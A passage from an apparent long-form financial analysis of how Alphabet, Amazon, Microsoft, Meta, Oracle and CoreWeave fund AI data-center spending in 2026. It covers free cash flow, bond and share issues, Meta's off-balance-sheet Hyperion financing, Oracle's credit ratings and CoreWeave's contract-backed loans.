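The ratios also leave out what Alphabet has promised to pay but doesn't yet owe as debt. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's September filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. That equals six years of Alphabet's current operating cash flow. The sum isn't comparable with debt, but the commitments are a better guide than Alphabet's bonds to how freely the company can act over the next few years.

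### Funding from cash flow, in theory and practice

Financial firms' expectations about how AI infrastructure would be funded have changed. In 2025, Goldman Sachs Asset Management expected operating cash flow to pay for about 90% of the spending. In 2026, the rating agency S&P expected the major hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow. In October, David Lebovitz, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, told Axios that free cash flow "kind of ran out".

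The first view is closer to the other two than it sounds, because a company whose operating cash flow covers 90% of its capital expenditure has negative free cash flow. Amazon's operating cash flow covered 80% of its capital expenditure over the 12 months to September 2026. Alphabet's covered 82% in the latest quarter, but more than all of it over the 12 months. Microsoft's covered all of it. For these three companies, the Goldman estimate was a little optimistic but not absurd. Spending has grown, however, so the same percentage gap is now larger in dollars. When Amazon was spending $65 billion a year, a 20% gap would have been $13 billion, and at today's pace it is $42 billion.

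The estimate looks much less accurate for the industry as a whole. A tenth of the $765 billion that Social Capital Research expects AI companies to spend in 2026 is about $77 billion, but the Fed had already counted more than $680 billion of new AI borrowing by October. Refinancing and borrowing ahead of need explain some of this ninefold difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Lebovitz's remark is fair for Amazon and, since the spring, for Alphabet, but not for Microsoft, where S&P's expectation hasn't come true either. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders, and share prices followed that divide after the October results. Alphabet's fell sharply and Amazon's dropped 7% in after-hours trading, while Microsoft's rose almost 3%. Cash doesn't fully explain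 these moves, because Alphabet had also grown more slowly than analysts expected and Amazon's results had missed their forecasts.

### Could they just spend less?

Alphabet and Amazon could close their gaps by building a little more slowly. Alphabet would have broken even in the September quarter if it had spent 18% less, which would still have been 77% more than it spent a year earlier. Amazon would have had to spend 20% less over the 12 months, which would still have been 45% more than in the year before, when it had positive free cash flow. Neither company would have needed to close a business or sell anything.

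Both would also have stayed very profitable, at least by operating profit, which is the better measure here because net income swings with the value of the companies' stakes in other firms. Amazon's net income was $30.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic were equal to more than half of that. Those gains bring in no cash until Amazon sells. Alphabet's net income fell in the September quarter partly because it recorded an $8.7 billion loss on shares it holds.

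Amazon may only have to slow the growth of its spending, not cut it. If its operating cash flow grows by 29% again, to about $217 billion, the gap will shrink as long as capital expenditure rises by less than 23%. Capital expenditure rose by 82% in the past year. Jassy expects AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told investors that Amazon can pay for its plans.

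That growth is the argument for not cutting spending at all. AWS sales rose 39% in the September quarter, revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48%, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026). AWS also has a backlog of $578 billion in signed contracts, and Microsoft has $677 billion. The companies can't deliver much of that without building more, so a sharp cut would delay or lose sales they have already made. Jassy also argues that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead, and his rivals presumably think the same about theirs. Alphabet and Amazon have both raised their 2026 spending plans during the year.

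How quickly the companies could slow their spending depends partly on what they are buying. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors, compared with half the year before. This gives Microsoft some room to cut spending, because a company can reduce its next chip order more easily than it can abandon a half-built data center. But chips wear out or become obsolete sooner, and Microsoft will have to replace them to keep the revenue they bring in. Some of the chip spending also reflects higher memory prices rather than additional computing capacity.

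These companies can cut spending, and their income would hold up if they did so by choice. But if they cut back because customers no longer wanted the computing, which is the case that would worry lenders most, their income would fall too. Alphabet has good protection against this because Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion of operating profit in the September quarter. Amazon is more exposed because AWS earned $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating profit, so a glut of computing would hurt the business that is supposed to repay the debt.

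Even then, Alphabet and Amazon would probably not be the first to fail. Alphabet has been renting extra capacity from other cloud companies because it can't build fast enough, and S&P Global notes that this costs more than using its own. If demand weakened, Alphabet would have good reason to fill its own data centers first and let those contracts lapse, leaving those companies with empty space.

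## Meta: bonds, new shares and a data center owned by another company

Meta had $81.6 billion in cash and securities at the start of 2026 and $82.5 billion at the end of September, but the total held steady only because it sold about $25 billion of bonds in between. In October and November it sold $37.5 billion of shares and roughly another $25 billion of bonds. These figures exclude the $27 billion that Beignet, a separate company, borrowed for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

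### Free cash flow in 2025 and 2026

The annual figures below come from Meta's January full-year results (Meta, 2026), and the figures for the first half of 2026 come from its July release (Meta, 2026). For the September quarter, capital expenditure and free cash flow come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and operating cash flow comes from 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* ("Meta's third-quarter net profit is $9.86 billion").

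| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 91.3 | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
| Quarter to March 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Quarter to June 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Meta's operating cash flow barely changed during 2026, while its quarterly capital expenditure rose by about 75%. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion over the full year, which leaves $49–59 billion for the December quarter. If operations bring in $36.2 billion, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, Meta will be $13–23 billion short and its free cash flow for the year will be negative. The shortfall may be smaller, because Meta forecasts revenue of $73–76 billion for the quarter, up from $59.9 billion a year earlier.

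Free cash flow also leaves out some payments that Meta can't easily avoid. When employees receive shares, Meta keeps some of them back and pays the employees' tax in cash, which cost $18.4 billion in 2025. Dividends cost another $5.3 billion. Meta therefore needs about $24 billion of free cash flow a year to stop its savings from falling, and it made $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It has already made the easiest cut, which was to share buybacks. It spent $26 billion on them in 2025, but nothing in the last quarter of that year or the first half of 2026.

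Legal bills will probably make this worse. Meta's operating profit fell 37% in the September quarter, mainly because of a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Operating cash flow rose by almost $3 billion from a year earlier, which suggests that Meta has not yet paid most of the settlement. It also faces a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico and has set aside an undisclosed amount for it (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). Paying both in full would cost about three times the free cash flow of those nine months.

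### Bonds maturing as late as 2065

Meta sold its first bonds in August 2022 and owed $28.8 billion at the end of 2024. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of bonds in one offering, maturing from 2030 to 2065. It raised $24.9 billion more in the June quarter of 2026, and in November it sold dollar notes and its first euro bonds. These sales raised about $80 billion in just over a year and nearly quadrupled its debt, to roughly $109 billion.

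The newer bonds cost more. Meta agreed to pay 5.75% on the 40-year bonds it sold in October 2025. The dollar notes from November 2026 mature sooner, by 2056, but Rijo reports coupons (annual interest payments) of up to 7.5%. Higher Treasury yields explain part of the increase. The euro bonds were cheaper, at 4.3% for those due in 2031 and 6.4% for those due in 2065, or about 5.3% on average.

Investors reportedly placed €53 billion of orders for Meta's €9 billion of euro bonds. Real demand was probably lower, because investors in a popular sale often ask for more than they want, expecting to receive only part of it. Even so, Meta seems likely to remain able to borrow, and the more immediate cost of its spending is the higher interest it pays.

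### The $95 billion share issue

In late October the press reported that Meta would raise $95 billion by selling shares. Meta's documents describe three sales, and only the smallest brought in cash immediately.

Meta's $12.5 billion share sale was of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend for a few years and then turns into ordinary shares, so Meta never has to repay the money. Meta split the stock into 250 million smaller units of $50 each and said it expected to give the underwriters an option on 37.5 million more.

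The second sale was of Class A shares, the ordinary kind that investors already trade. Meta increased it from a planned $22.5 billion to $25 billion. Meta (2026) announced the pricing of both offerings on 26 October, so both sales are firm. But Meta sold the Class A shares through forward agreements, under which two banks arranged to borrow 40 million existing shares and sell them to investors at $625 each. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), Meta will later issue new shares to the banks and collect about $24.9 billion, on dates it chooses up to 19 November 2027. Meta has secured money for 2027 without having to issue the shares until it needs the cash.

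Meta may raise the remaining $60 billion by gradually selling a new Class C stock on the open market, but it has signed no agreement and doesn't expect to begin before 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) sets 19 January 2027 as the date the new class will be created. Class C shares carry no votes, so Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can raise money from new shareholders without weakening his control. Holding companies of Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, control about 56% of the votes and approved the change on their own.

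If Meta sells all of it, the total will be $97.5 billion, or about 6% of the company's value at $625 a share. Investors asked for about five times the Class A shares on offer, at a price only 2.7% below the market, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026) ("Meta's $25 billion share sale about five times subscribed"). Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had indicated that they might buy up to $5 billion of the Class A shares. All three design AI chips, so some of their money could return to them as orders.

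Meta warned investors that it would have to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta plans $95bn stock offering to bankroll AI expansion* (2026).

### How the Hyperion deal works

Hyperion is in Richland Parish, in northeastern Louisiana. Meta announced it in 2024 as a $10 billion project and began building it with its own money. In October 2025, Meta moved the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm that specializes in private credit, took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Meta estimated that the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion to develop. Meta pays for the chips separately, whereas in some other deals the financing vehicle owns the chips too.

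Beignet holds Blue Owl's 80% stake and issued $27 billion of bonds, which pay 6.58% and mature in 2049. Pimco, one of the largest bond investors, reportedly bought about $18 billion of them, and BlackRock's funds were among the other buyers. Blue Owl itself reportedly invested only about $2.5 billion. Meta received $2.55 billion from the deal, which its accounts for the last quarter of 2025 list as a "Venture distribution".

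Meta will rent the entire campus from 2029 under a four-year lease that it can extend. According to its filings, the rent for those four years is about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Beignet's 80% share is about $2.5 billion a year, almost exactly the amount needed to repay $27 billion in equal installments over 20 years at 6.58%. The rent therefore seems to have been set to pay off the bonds by 2049 if Meta stays for the whole period.

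If Meta left in 2033, after one lease, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion on that schedule. To protect the lenders, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than a guaranteed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap of about $28 billion. For example, if the guaranteed amount in 2033 were $24 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would pay $9 billion, on top of the $12.3 billion it had already paid in rent.

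The guarantee ends around 2045, four years before the bonds mature. If Meta then extends its lease by four years, its rent would continue until they mature. If it leaves instead, the guarantee should still apply. The lenders' main risk is therefore that Meta can't pay, and S&P accordingly rated Beignet's bonds A+, one grade below Meta's own AA−.

Hyperion has since outgrown the plan that the bonds paid for. In July 2026 Meta raised the budget to about $50 billion. Stan (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*, gives "over $50bn", while 李, in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心* ("Meta puts another $40 billion into its Louisiana data center"), gives $50 billion as the maximum. The relevant increase for tracking the debt is from $27 billion, though both articles compare the new budget with the original $10 billion. The enlarged campus would have five gigawatts of capacity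 and be complete in 2036.

*Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the new figure as an infrastructure budget, which suggests it still excludes the chips. If chips make up over half the cost of a data center, as Kedrosky estimates, filling the campus with them would cost Meta at least another $50 billion.

### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

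Under American accounting rules, Hyperion's owner is a variable interest entity, a company whose owners have invested too little to cover its likely losses or lack the control that owners normally have. Another business must include such an entity's assets and debts on its own balance sheet if it is the "primary beneficiary", meaning that it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's results and could gain or lose a significant amount from the entity.

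Meta clearly meets the second condition through its 20% stake and its guarantee, so the treatment depends on power. Meta says it doesn't direct the activities that matter most, and Blue Owl's 80% stake supports this. But Meta is the only tenant and manages both the construction and the property for the venture. The rule requires a judgment about which activities matter most. Meta's case looks weak if they are building and running the campus, and better if they are selling it or finding a new tenant after Meta leaves.

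When the lease begins in 2029, Meta has to record as a liability only the rent for periods in which it is "reasonably certain" to stay. It has to add a guarantee payment only if it will probably have to make one. If Meta counts only the first four years and uses an interest rate of 6.5%, the liability will be about $10.5 billion, less than 40% of what Beignet borrowed.

These assumptions are hard to reconcile with Meta's plans. The first lease would end in 2033, three years before the enlarged campus is finished. 李 reports that Meta will also pay for ten new power plants and about 240 miles of transmission lines, and that its president, Dina Powell McCormick, wants the company to be a long-term investor in Louisiana. Meta therefore seems likely to renew. It can reply that "reasonably certain" is a strict standard and that nobody knows how much computing it will need in 2033. But if its needs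 fall because AI has disappointed, the campus will probably have lost value too, making the guarantee expensive.

### Meta's debt with Hyperion included

Adding all of Beignet's bonds to Meta's debt raises it by a quarter. A broader count would also include the lease liabilities already on Meta's balance sheet, which were $28.7 billion in June.

| What the total includes | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
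| Meta's own bonds, mid-November 2026 | about 109 |
| The same, plus Beignet's bonds | about 136 |
| The same, plus Meta's lease liabilities in June | about 165 |

Counting all $27 billion assumes that Meta will either stay until 2049 or cover the lenders' losses. Someone who thinks Meta might well leave at no cost could add only the $10.5 billion value of the first lease, for a total of about $120 billion. Counting the full $27 billion is the better guide to Meta's risk, because Meta is most likely to leave without paying when other companies want the campus, and lenders would then have little to worry about.

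Meta can manage even $136 billion of debt. Its operating profit was about $79 billion in the 12 months to September, after the legal charges. Its own bonds equal 1.4 years of that profit, or 1.7 years with Hyperion included. At 6.57%, the rate used earlier for Alphabet, operating profit would cover the interest on the $136 billion nearly nine times.

At the end of 2025 Meta had $23 billion more in cash and securities than it owed. By September that surplus was gone, if its debt was still about the $83.7 billion it reported for June. Including Hyperion's debt, Meta's net debt was about $28 billion. The shares Meta sold in October should bring in about $37 billion by November 2027, enough to offset Hyperion's debt, but shortfalls like the one likely in the December quarter would soon use up the money.

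### Does the deal hide borrowing?

Critics object that Meta needed a data center and could have borrowed to build it, but instead arranged for another company to borrow, backed by Meta's promises. In a comparison of debt totals, Meta therefore appears to owe $27 billion less than a company that built the same campus with its own bonds. Beignet also borrowed at a higher rate, 6.58%, which was roughly one percentage point more than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds that month. The difference was about $270 million a year at the start, and Meta covers most of it through its rent.

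Defenders answer the charge of secrecy by noting that Meta has disclosed the ownership, the lease and the guarantee, so a careful lender can add the debt back. That is a good answer, but disclosure doesn't help people who rely on headline totals. Meta's filings also disclose much larger commitments, including what Rijo puts at $454.5 billion for AI, and these will matter more than Hyperion to whether Meta can pay its bills.

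The other defense is that outside investors carry some of the risk. Blue Owl does, because its investment could lose value if the campus is worth little once the guarantee has expired. The bondholders, who supplied about ten times as much money, carry much less risk because Meta's rent and guarantee back their bonds.

The arrangement does give Meta some flexibility. If its plans change while data centers remain scarce, it can hand back the campus and owe nothing more, which it could not do with a building financed by its own bonds. But in a glut of computing, leaving could cost Meta billions while its other data centers were also losing value. If Meta finances the other $23 billion of the enlarged campus in the same way, its debt including Hyperion would rise to about $159 billion, with close to a third of it on other companies' balance sheets.

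## Oracle: borrowing to serve a few large customers

Oracle sells databases and business software, and has recently become one of the main builders of computing capacity for AI companies. It began this work with far less spare cash than Alphabet or Meta, so it has depended on investors from the start. In August 2025 it held about $10 billion. A year later it held about $39 billion, including some that it can't freely spend, even though its free cash flow over those 12 months was minus $28.7 billion.

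### Cash flow and contracted revenue

In its September results release, Oracle (2026) reported free cash flow for each of the last five quarters. The table shows these figures and Oracle's backlog of signed contracts.

| Quarter to (billions of dollars) | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 | 455 |
| November 2025 | 2.1 | 12.0 | −10.0 | 523 |
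| February 2026 | 7.2 | 18.6 | −11.5 | 553 |
| May 2026 | 14.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 | 638 |
| August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 664 |

Much of the recent improvement came from customers paying early. Almost half of the August quarter's operating cash flow, $11.4 billion, was prepayments with a "significant financing component". This means the customer pays so far ahead that it is in effect lending Oracle money, which Oracle repays by providing computing. Without these prepayments, free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion.

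Interest cost Oracle $1.43 billion in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Operating profit of $6.7 billion covered it 4.7 times. At the 6.57% rate used earlier for Alphabet and Meta, profit would cover the interest on Oracle's $125 billion of debt only 3.3 times, which is close to the level at which lenders usually start to worry. Alphabet's profit would cover its interest nearly 22 times at the same rate.

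In July, S&P estimated that about half of Oracle's backlog, then $638 billion, depended on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). That fits the reported size of OpenAI's contract, $300 billion over five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal*). The contract averages $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's entire revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026.

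Meta and Nvidia are also large customers. Oracle singled out their new commitments when its backlog rose by $68 billion in the November 2025 quarter. Nvidia also supplies Oracle with chips.

Oracle expects about half of the backlog to become revenue within 36 months, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the September earnings call, *甲骨文电话会* (2026) ("Oracle's earnings call"). That would be about $110 billion a year, while Oracle forecasts total revenue of at least $90 billion for fiscal 2027, which ends in May. To reach $110 billion a year, Oracle would have to open data centers quickly.

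### The money raised since September 2025

Oracle's long-term borrowings rose from $85.3 billion in May 2025 to $100 billion that November and $122.3 billion in May 2026. Much of the later increase came from a program announced in February to raise up to $50 billion from bonds and shares. Within days Oracle had sold $30 billion of bonds and preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares. It said it did not expect to issue more bonds in 2026 beyond that program.

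In June, Oracle planned to raise another $40 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*. Over the summer it sold $20 billion of ordinary shares, gradually and at market prices. Shareholders therefore paid for most of the quarter's buildout, and Oracle's net debt fell by about $9 billion even though its free cash flow was negative.

On 28 October, Oracle told investors it would raise no more than $20 billion from capital markets for its fiscal 2027–2030 investment cycle, half in shares and half in debt, not counting refinancing. It raised the full amount on 2 November. The shares sold at $116, 11.2% below the previous Friday's close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

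Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, criticizes Oracle for using up in less than a week a limit meant to last until 2030. Raising the money early doesn't break the promise, and it protects Oracle if markets get worse. But Oracle now has no room under its own limit for a cost overrun. The November bonds also went beyond what it had expected in February, which is a reason to treat the new limit as a plan and not a guarantee. Shareholders still seem to have been reassured. Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6%*, reports that the stock rose 6% the day after the sale.

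The new bonds carry high interest rates. They mature between 2029 and 2046 and pay 7% to 8.65%, while Oracle's interest bill for the August quarter works out at about 4.5% a year on its existing debt. Meta's November dollar bonds pay at most 7.5%, even though some mature ten years later than Oracle's longest.

Oracle's own borrowing is only part of what lenders have put into its data centers. It rents many sites from developers, whose construction loans don't appear in its accounts. Its long-term lease liabilities, which give some idea of how fast this renting has grown, rose from $11.5 billion in May 2025 to $30.6 billion in August 2026. Leases on buildings still under construction would add to that total.

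### Who pays if a site is late

The cost of a delay depends on when it happens, because a tenant's rent typically starts when the developer hands over a usable building. If construction runs late, the developer keeps paying interest on its loan without receiving rent. Oracle owes no rent yet, but it can't bill its customer either, and it may already have paid for chips. At 8% interest, $10 billion of idle chips costs about $67 million a month. If the chips last six years, they also lose about $140 million in value each month.

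If the building is ready but the chips or the network are late, Oracle usually has to pay rent while earning nothing from the site. Either company could bear the loss from a power shortage, depending on which of them promised to supply the power. The customer may also be entitled to a discount, or to cancel after a long enough delay. The penalties in Oracle's own contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't say how much a late site would cost it.

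Analysts asked in September about possible delays at Oracle's sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, replied that neither site would affect the forecasts for fiscal 2027. He said large sites open in stages, so one delay wouldn't cause a sudden drop in revenue. Oracle was still seeking an air permit in New Mexico and working with regulators on the power supply in Wisconsin. His answer covers only the period to the end of fiscal 2027 in May, and Oracle needs much of its growth to come after that.

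Six of the eight buildings at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, were already in use. In November, Oracle said that the campus was nearly complete and that its next large site, in Shackelford County, had all its permits.

### Credit ratings and credit default swaps

S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, on 9 July 2026. The other two large agencies, Moody's and Fitch, kept their ratings one grade higher in their latest decisions, reported in Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) ("Moody's affirms Oracle's Baa2 rating, outlook still negative") and *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026) ("Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating").

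| Agency | Rating | Cuts needed to lose investment grade | Outlook | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB− | 1 | stable | cut, 9 July |
| Moody's | Baa2 | 2 | negative | affirmed, 2 November |
| Fitch | BBB | 2 | stable | affirmed, 2 November |

A negative outlook means Moody's is more likely to cut the rating than raise it over the next year or two. Fitch considers Oracle's financial flexibility ample, citing more than $37 billion of cash and securities.

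S&P cited rising capital expenditure, an uncertain path to profit, a fast-changing industry and dependence on a few customers as reasons for the downgrade, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) ("S&P cuts Oracle's long-term rating to BBB−"). S&P forecast a free cash flow deficit of about $42 billion for fiscal 2027, almost double its earlier estimate.

S&P could cut Oracle's rating again if the company's debt grows faster than its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) or if its free cash flow isn't positive in 2028. Oracle may find the second outcome hard to avoid even if everything goes to plan, because it expects positive free cash flow only in the second half of fiscal 2028. If S&P judges the whole year, a large deficit in the first half could outweigh the surplus.

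S&P's investment-grade rating for Oracle assumes that the company's finances will improve. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, quotes S&P analysts who conceded that Oracle's current figures were not those of an investment-grade company. They were giving it time because they expected its AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years. Koharki, an accounting professor, thinks this is too generous. S&P's forecasts have debt rising 412% from 2022 to 2028 but interest costs rising only 271%, which Koharki says would require much lower interest rates. Accounting rules could explain part of the gap, since companies add interest on unfinished buildings to the cost of the buildings instead of reporting it as an expense. But with new bonds at 7% or more, the forecast still looks optimistic.

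Traders of credit default swaps have also become more worried about Oracle. An early sign came in November 2025, when a measure of Oracle's risk hit a three-year high. By September 2026, five-year protection cost more than 200 basis points a year, which Koharki says last happened during the 2008 financial crisis. That price implies a roughly 3% chance of default each year, which is high for an investment-grade company but does not mean that investors expect Oracle to fail.

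### What losing investment grade would do

One more cut by S&P would not immediately push Oracle out of the investment-grade market. Bloomberg's main index of US corporate bonds uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, and with only S&P below investment grade, Oracle's middle rating would still be BBB. Oracle would drop out of the index only if Moody's or Fitch also cut its rating by two grades. But some investors have stricter rules and might sell after the S&P cut alone.

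If Oracle left the index, funds that track the index would have to sell its bonds regardless of price. Insurers would have to hold more capital against the bonds, so many would want fewer. The remaining buyers would mostly be high-yield funds, whose market is small for a company of Oracle's size. US high-yield bonds total roughly $1.5 trillion. Including the November bonds, Oracle owes about $135 billion, equal to 9% of that market, and many funds limit any one borrower to a few percent. Oracle would have to offer higher interest to attract enough new buyers.

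Oracle would pay the extra cost only as its existing bonds fell due. In August, it had $7.6 billion of debt due within a year. If a downgrade added two percentage points to the cost of refinancing that debt, the extra interest would be about $150 million a year, less than 1% of operating profit at the August quarter's pace. Losing access to lenders would do more damage than the higher rate. Suppliers might also want payment sooner, and developers could find it harder to borrow against an Oracle lease, which would slow construction of the sites that are supposed to bring in the cash.

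### If OpenAI pays late or renegotiates

OpenAI pays Oracle with money from its customers and, where that falls short, from its investors. Oracle uses its revenue to pay its chip suppliers, its lenders and the developers it rents from, who use the rent to repay their own lenders. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Oracle would be affected first. As Quirke points out, Oracle has made long-term commitments to serve OpenAI and would still have to meet them in full if OpenAI's payments slowed. The developers' lenders would be in trouble only if Oracle stopped paying rent.

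Oracle could survive a late payment from OpenAI. OpenAI would owe $15 billion a quarter at the contract's average rate, and Oracle had $37 billion of cash and securities before it raised $20 billion in November. It could also suspend its dividends, which cost $1.57 billion in the August quarter, slightly more than its interest expense.

A permanent price cut would be worse. Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. If OpenAI negotiated 25% off an annual bill of $60 billion, Oracle would lose $15 billion, or half of that target. A 50% cut would eliminate it, before any savings on electricity and tax. The effect depends on how the contract spreads its payments over the five years. OpenAI would have a strong bargaining position because Oracle would have few other customers able to take that much computing at once.

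Oracle could still rent the chips to someone else. Magouyrk said that every chip contract expiring in the August quarter had been renewed or resold for 20% more than the original price, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence that computing capacity is scarce now, but weaker evidence that Oracle could re-rent the chips if OpenAI couldn't pay, because other customers would probably be cutting back too.

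Oracle's older business gives bondholders some protection. Software support brought in $4.9 billion in the August quarter, more than three times the interest bill, and that revenue has barely changed in a year. Bondholders would probably face a downgrade and falling bond prices long before Oracle missed an interest payment.

### Oracle's reply

On 20 November, Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract and called any contrary reports wrong. It expects to pay for its own growth from fiscal 2029. Oracle mainly argues that a large backlog doesn't require equally large borrowing, because customers increasingly pay for the chips. Some pay in advance so Oracle can buy the chips, and others buy their own and have Oracle run them. Oracle says that more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the August quarter required no extra fundraising.

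This reduces Oracle's risk because a customer that owns the chips bears the loss if they become obsolete, though Oracle may still owe rent on the building if the customer leaves. But the promise of no extra fundraising applied to new contracts, and the OpenAI partnership dates from 2025. For the whole investment cycle, Oracle also counts on vendor financing, in which suppliers let it pay after delivery. Oracle has to repay this money too, and EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) notes that it comes in addition to the $20 billion limit.

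Oracle's claim to be fully funded is plausible for fiscal 2027. Its August cash and securities plus the November money come to about $57 billion. S&P forecast a deficit of $42 billion for the year, of which $5.4 billion came in the first quarter. If that forecast is right, the remaining $36.6 billion and nearly $5 billion in dividends would leave Oracle with about $16 billion in May 2027, provided it refinanced any debt that fell due. The deficit may well be smaller than forecast, because customer prepayments held it down in the first quarter.

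The first half of fiscal 2028 is less certain, because Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half. It would have to cover that period with its remaining cash, further prepayments and credit from suppliers. If OpenAI fell behind or a large site opened six months late, Oracle would probably have to choose between building more slowly and breaking its own limit on fundraising.

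## CoreWeave: loans secured by chips and customer contracts

CoreWeave rents out AI chips, mainly to Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and has no older business like Oracle's to support it. It borrows for most of what it builds. In early December 2026, one of its financing vehicles borrowed $4.35 billion at roughly 7% to serve a contract with Meta. About a week earlier, CoreWeave's ordinary bonds had traded at a yield of almost 18%. Meta's payments go first to the vehicle's lenders, while the bondholders depend on whatever reaches CoreWeave afterwards.

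### How a contract becomes a loan

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, calls the structure "the box". He described it in an interview that the All-In hosts replayed on 17 October. CoreWeave first signs a customer, such as Microsoft, to a fixed-price contract that typically runs four or five years. It then puts the contract into a special purpose vehicle, along with Nvidia chips and an agreement for data center space. The vehicle borrows against the contract and the chips.

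Once the chips are running, the customer pays the vehicle. The vehicle uses that money to pay for the data center and electricity, then to pay interest and repay part of the loan. It passes anything left over to CoreWeave.

Most of these loans are delayed draw term loans, which means the lenders commit the full amount at the start and the vehicle draws it as equipment arrives. The loans usually don't cover the whole cost. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave* that one older loan advances 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another, reportedly Microsoft's and OpenAI's. CoreWeave said the December loan would finance more than 90% of the related capital expenditure.

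Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) ("CoreWeave completes $4.35 billion loan"). If its vehicles borrowed 90% of that, CoreWeave would need $4.6 billion from elsewhere, or $11.5 billion if they borrowed 75%. Some of this will come from customers, who should pay about $9 billion in advance over the three months from November, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. CoreWeave can also sell up to 35 million new shares, which would have raised about $1.9 billion at the closing price on 3 December.

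CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, so customers owe the money whether or not they use the chips, but only for computing that CoreWeave has made available. OpenAI can cancel an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control, and reclaim any fees it has paid for services it hasn't received. Meta's agreement has a similar clause. A lender whose loan is secured by these contracts therefore depends on CoreWeave to deliver the computing as well as on the customer to pay.

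### Why the box borrows more cheaply

CoreWeave's four main chip loans of 2026 show how much the customer matters. The spreads below are in percentage points over a benchmark, usually SOFR, the rate on overnight loans secured by US Treasuries.

| Loan | Billions of dollars | Spread | Contracts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8.5 | 2.25 | reportedly Meta's |
| May | 3.1 | 4.50 | customer undisclosed |
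| August | 2.6 | 5.50 | three years on average |
| December | 4.35 | 3.00 | Meta's |

CoreWeave (2026) announced that Moody's had rated the March loan A3, comfortably within investment grade, and that the loan's fixed-rate portion cost about 5.9%. In May, CoreWeave paid twice the March spread on a loan that the agencies rated below investment grade, at Ba2 and BB+, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

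CoreWeave designed the August loan for shorter contracts. It matures in 2031, about two years after the average contract backing it ends, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, adds that the customers had low credit ratings or none. Lenders charged 3.25 points more than in March for an otherwise similar loan.

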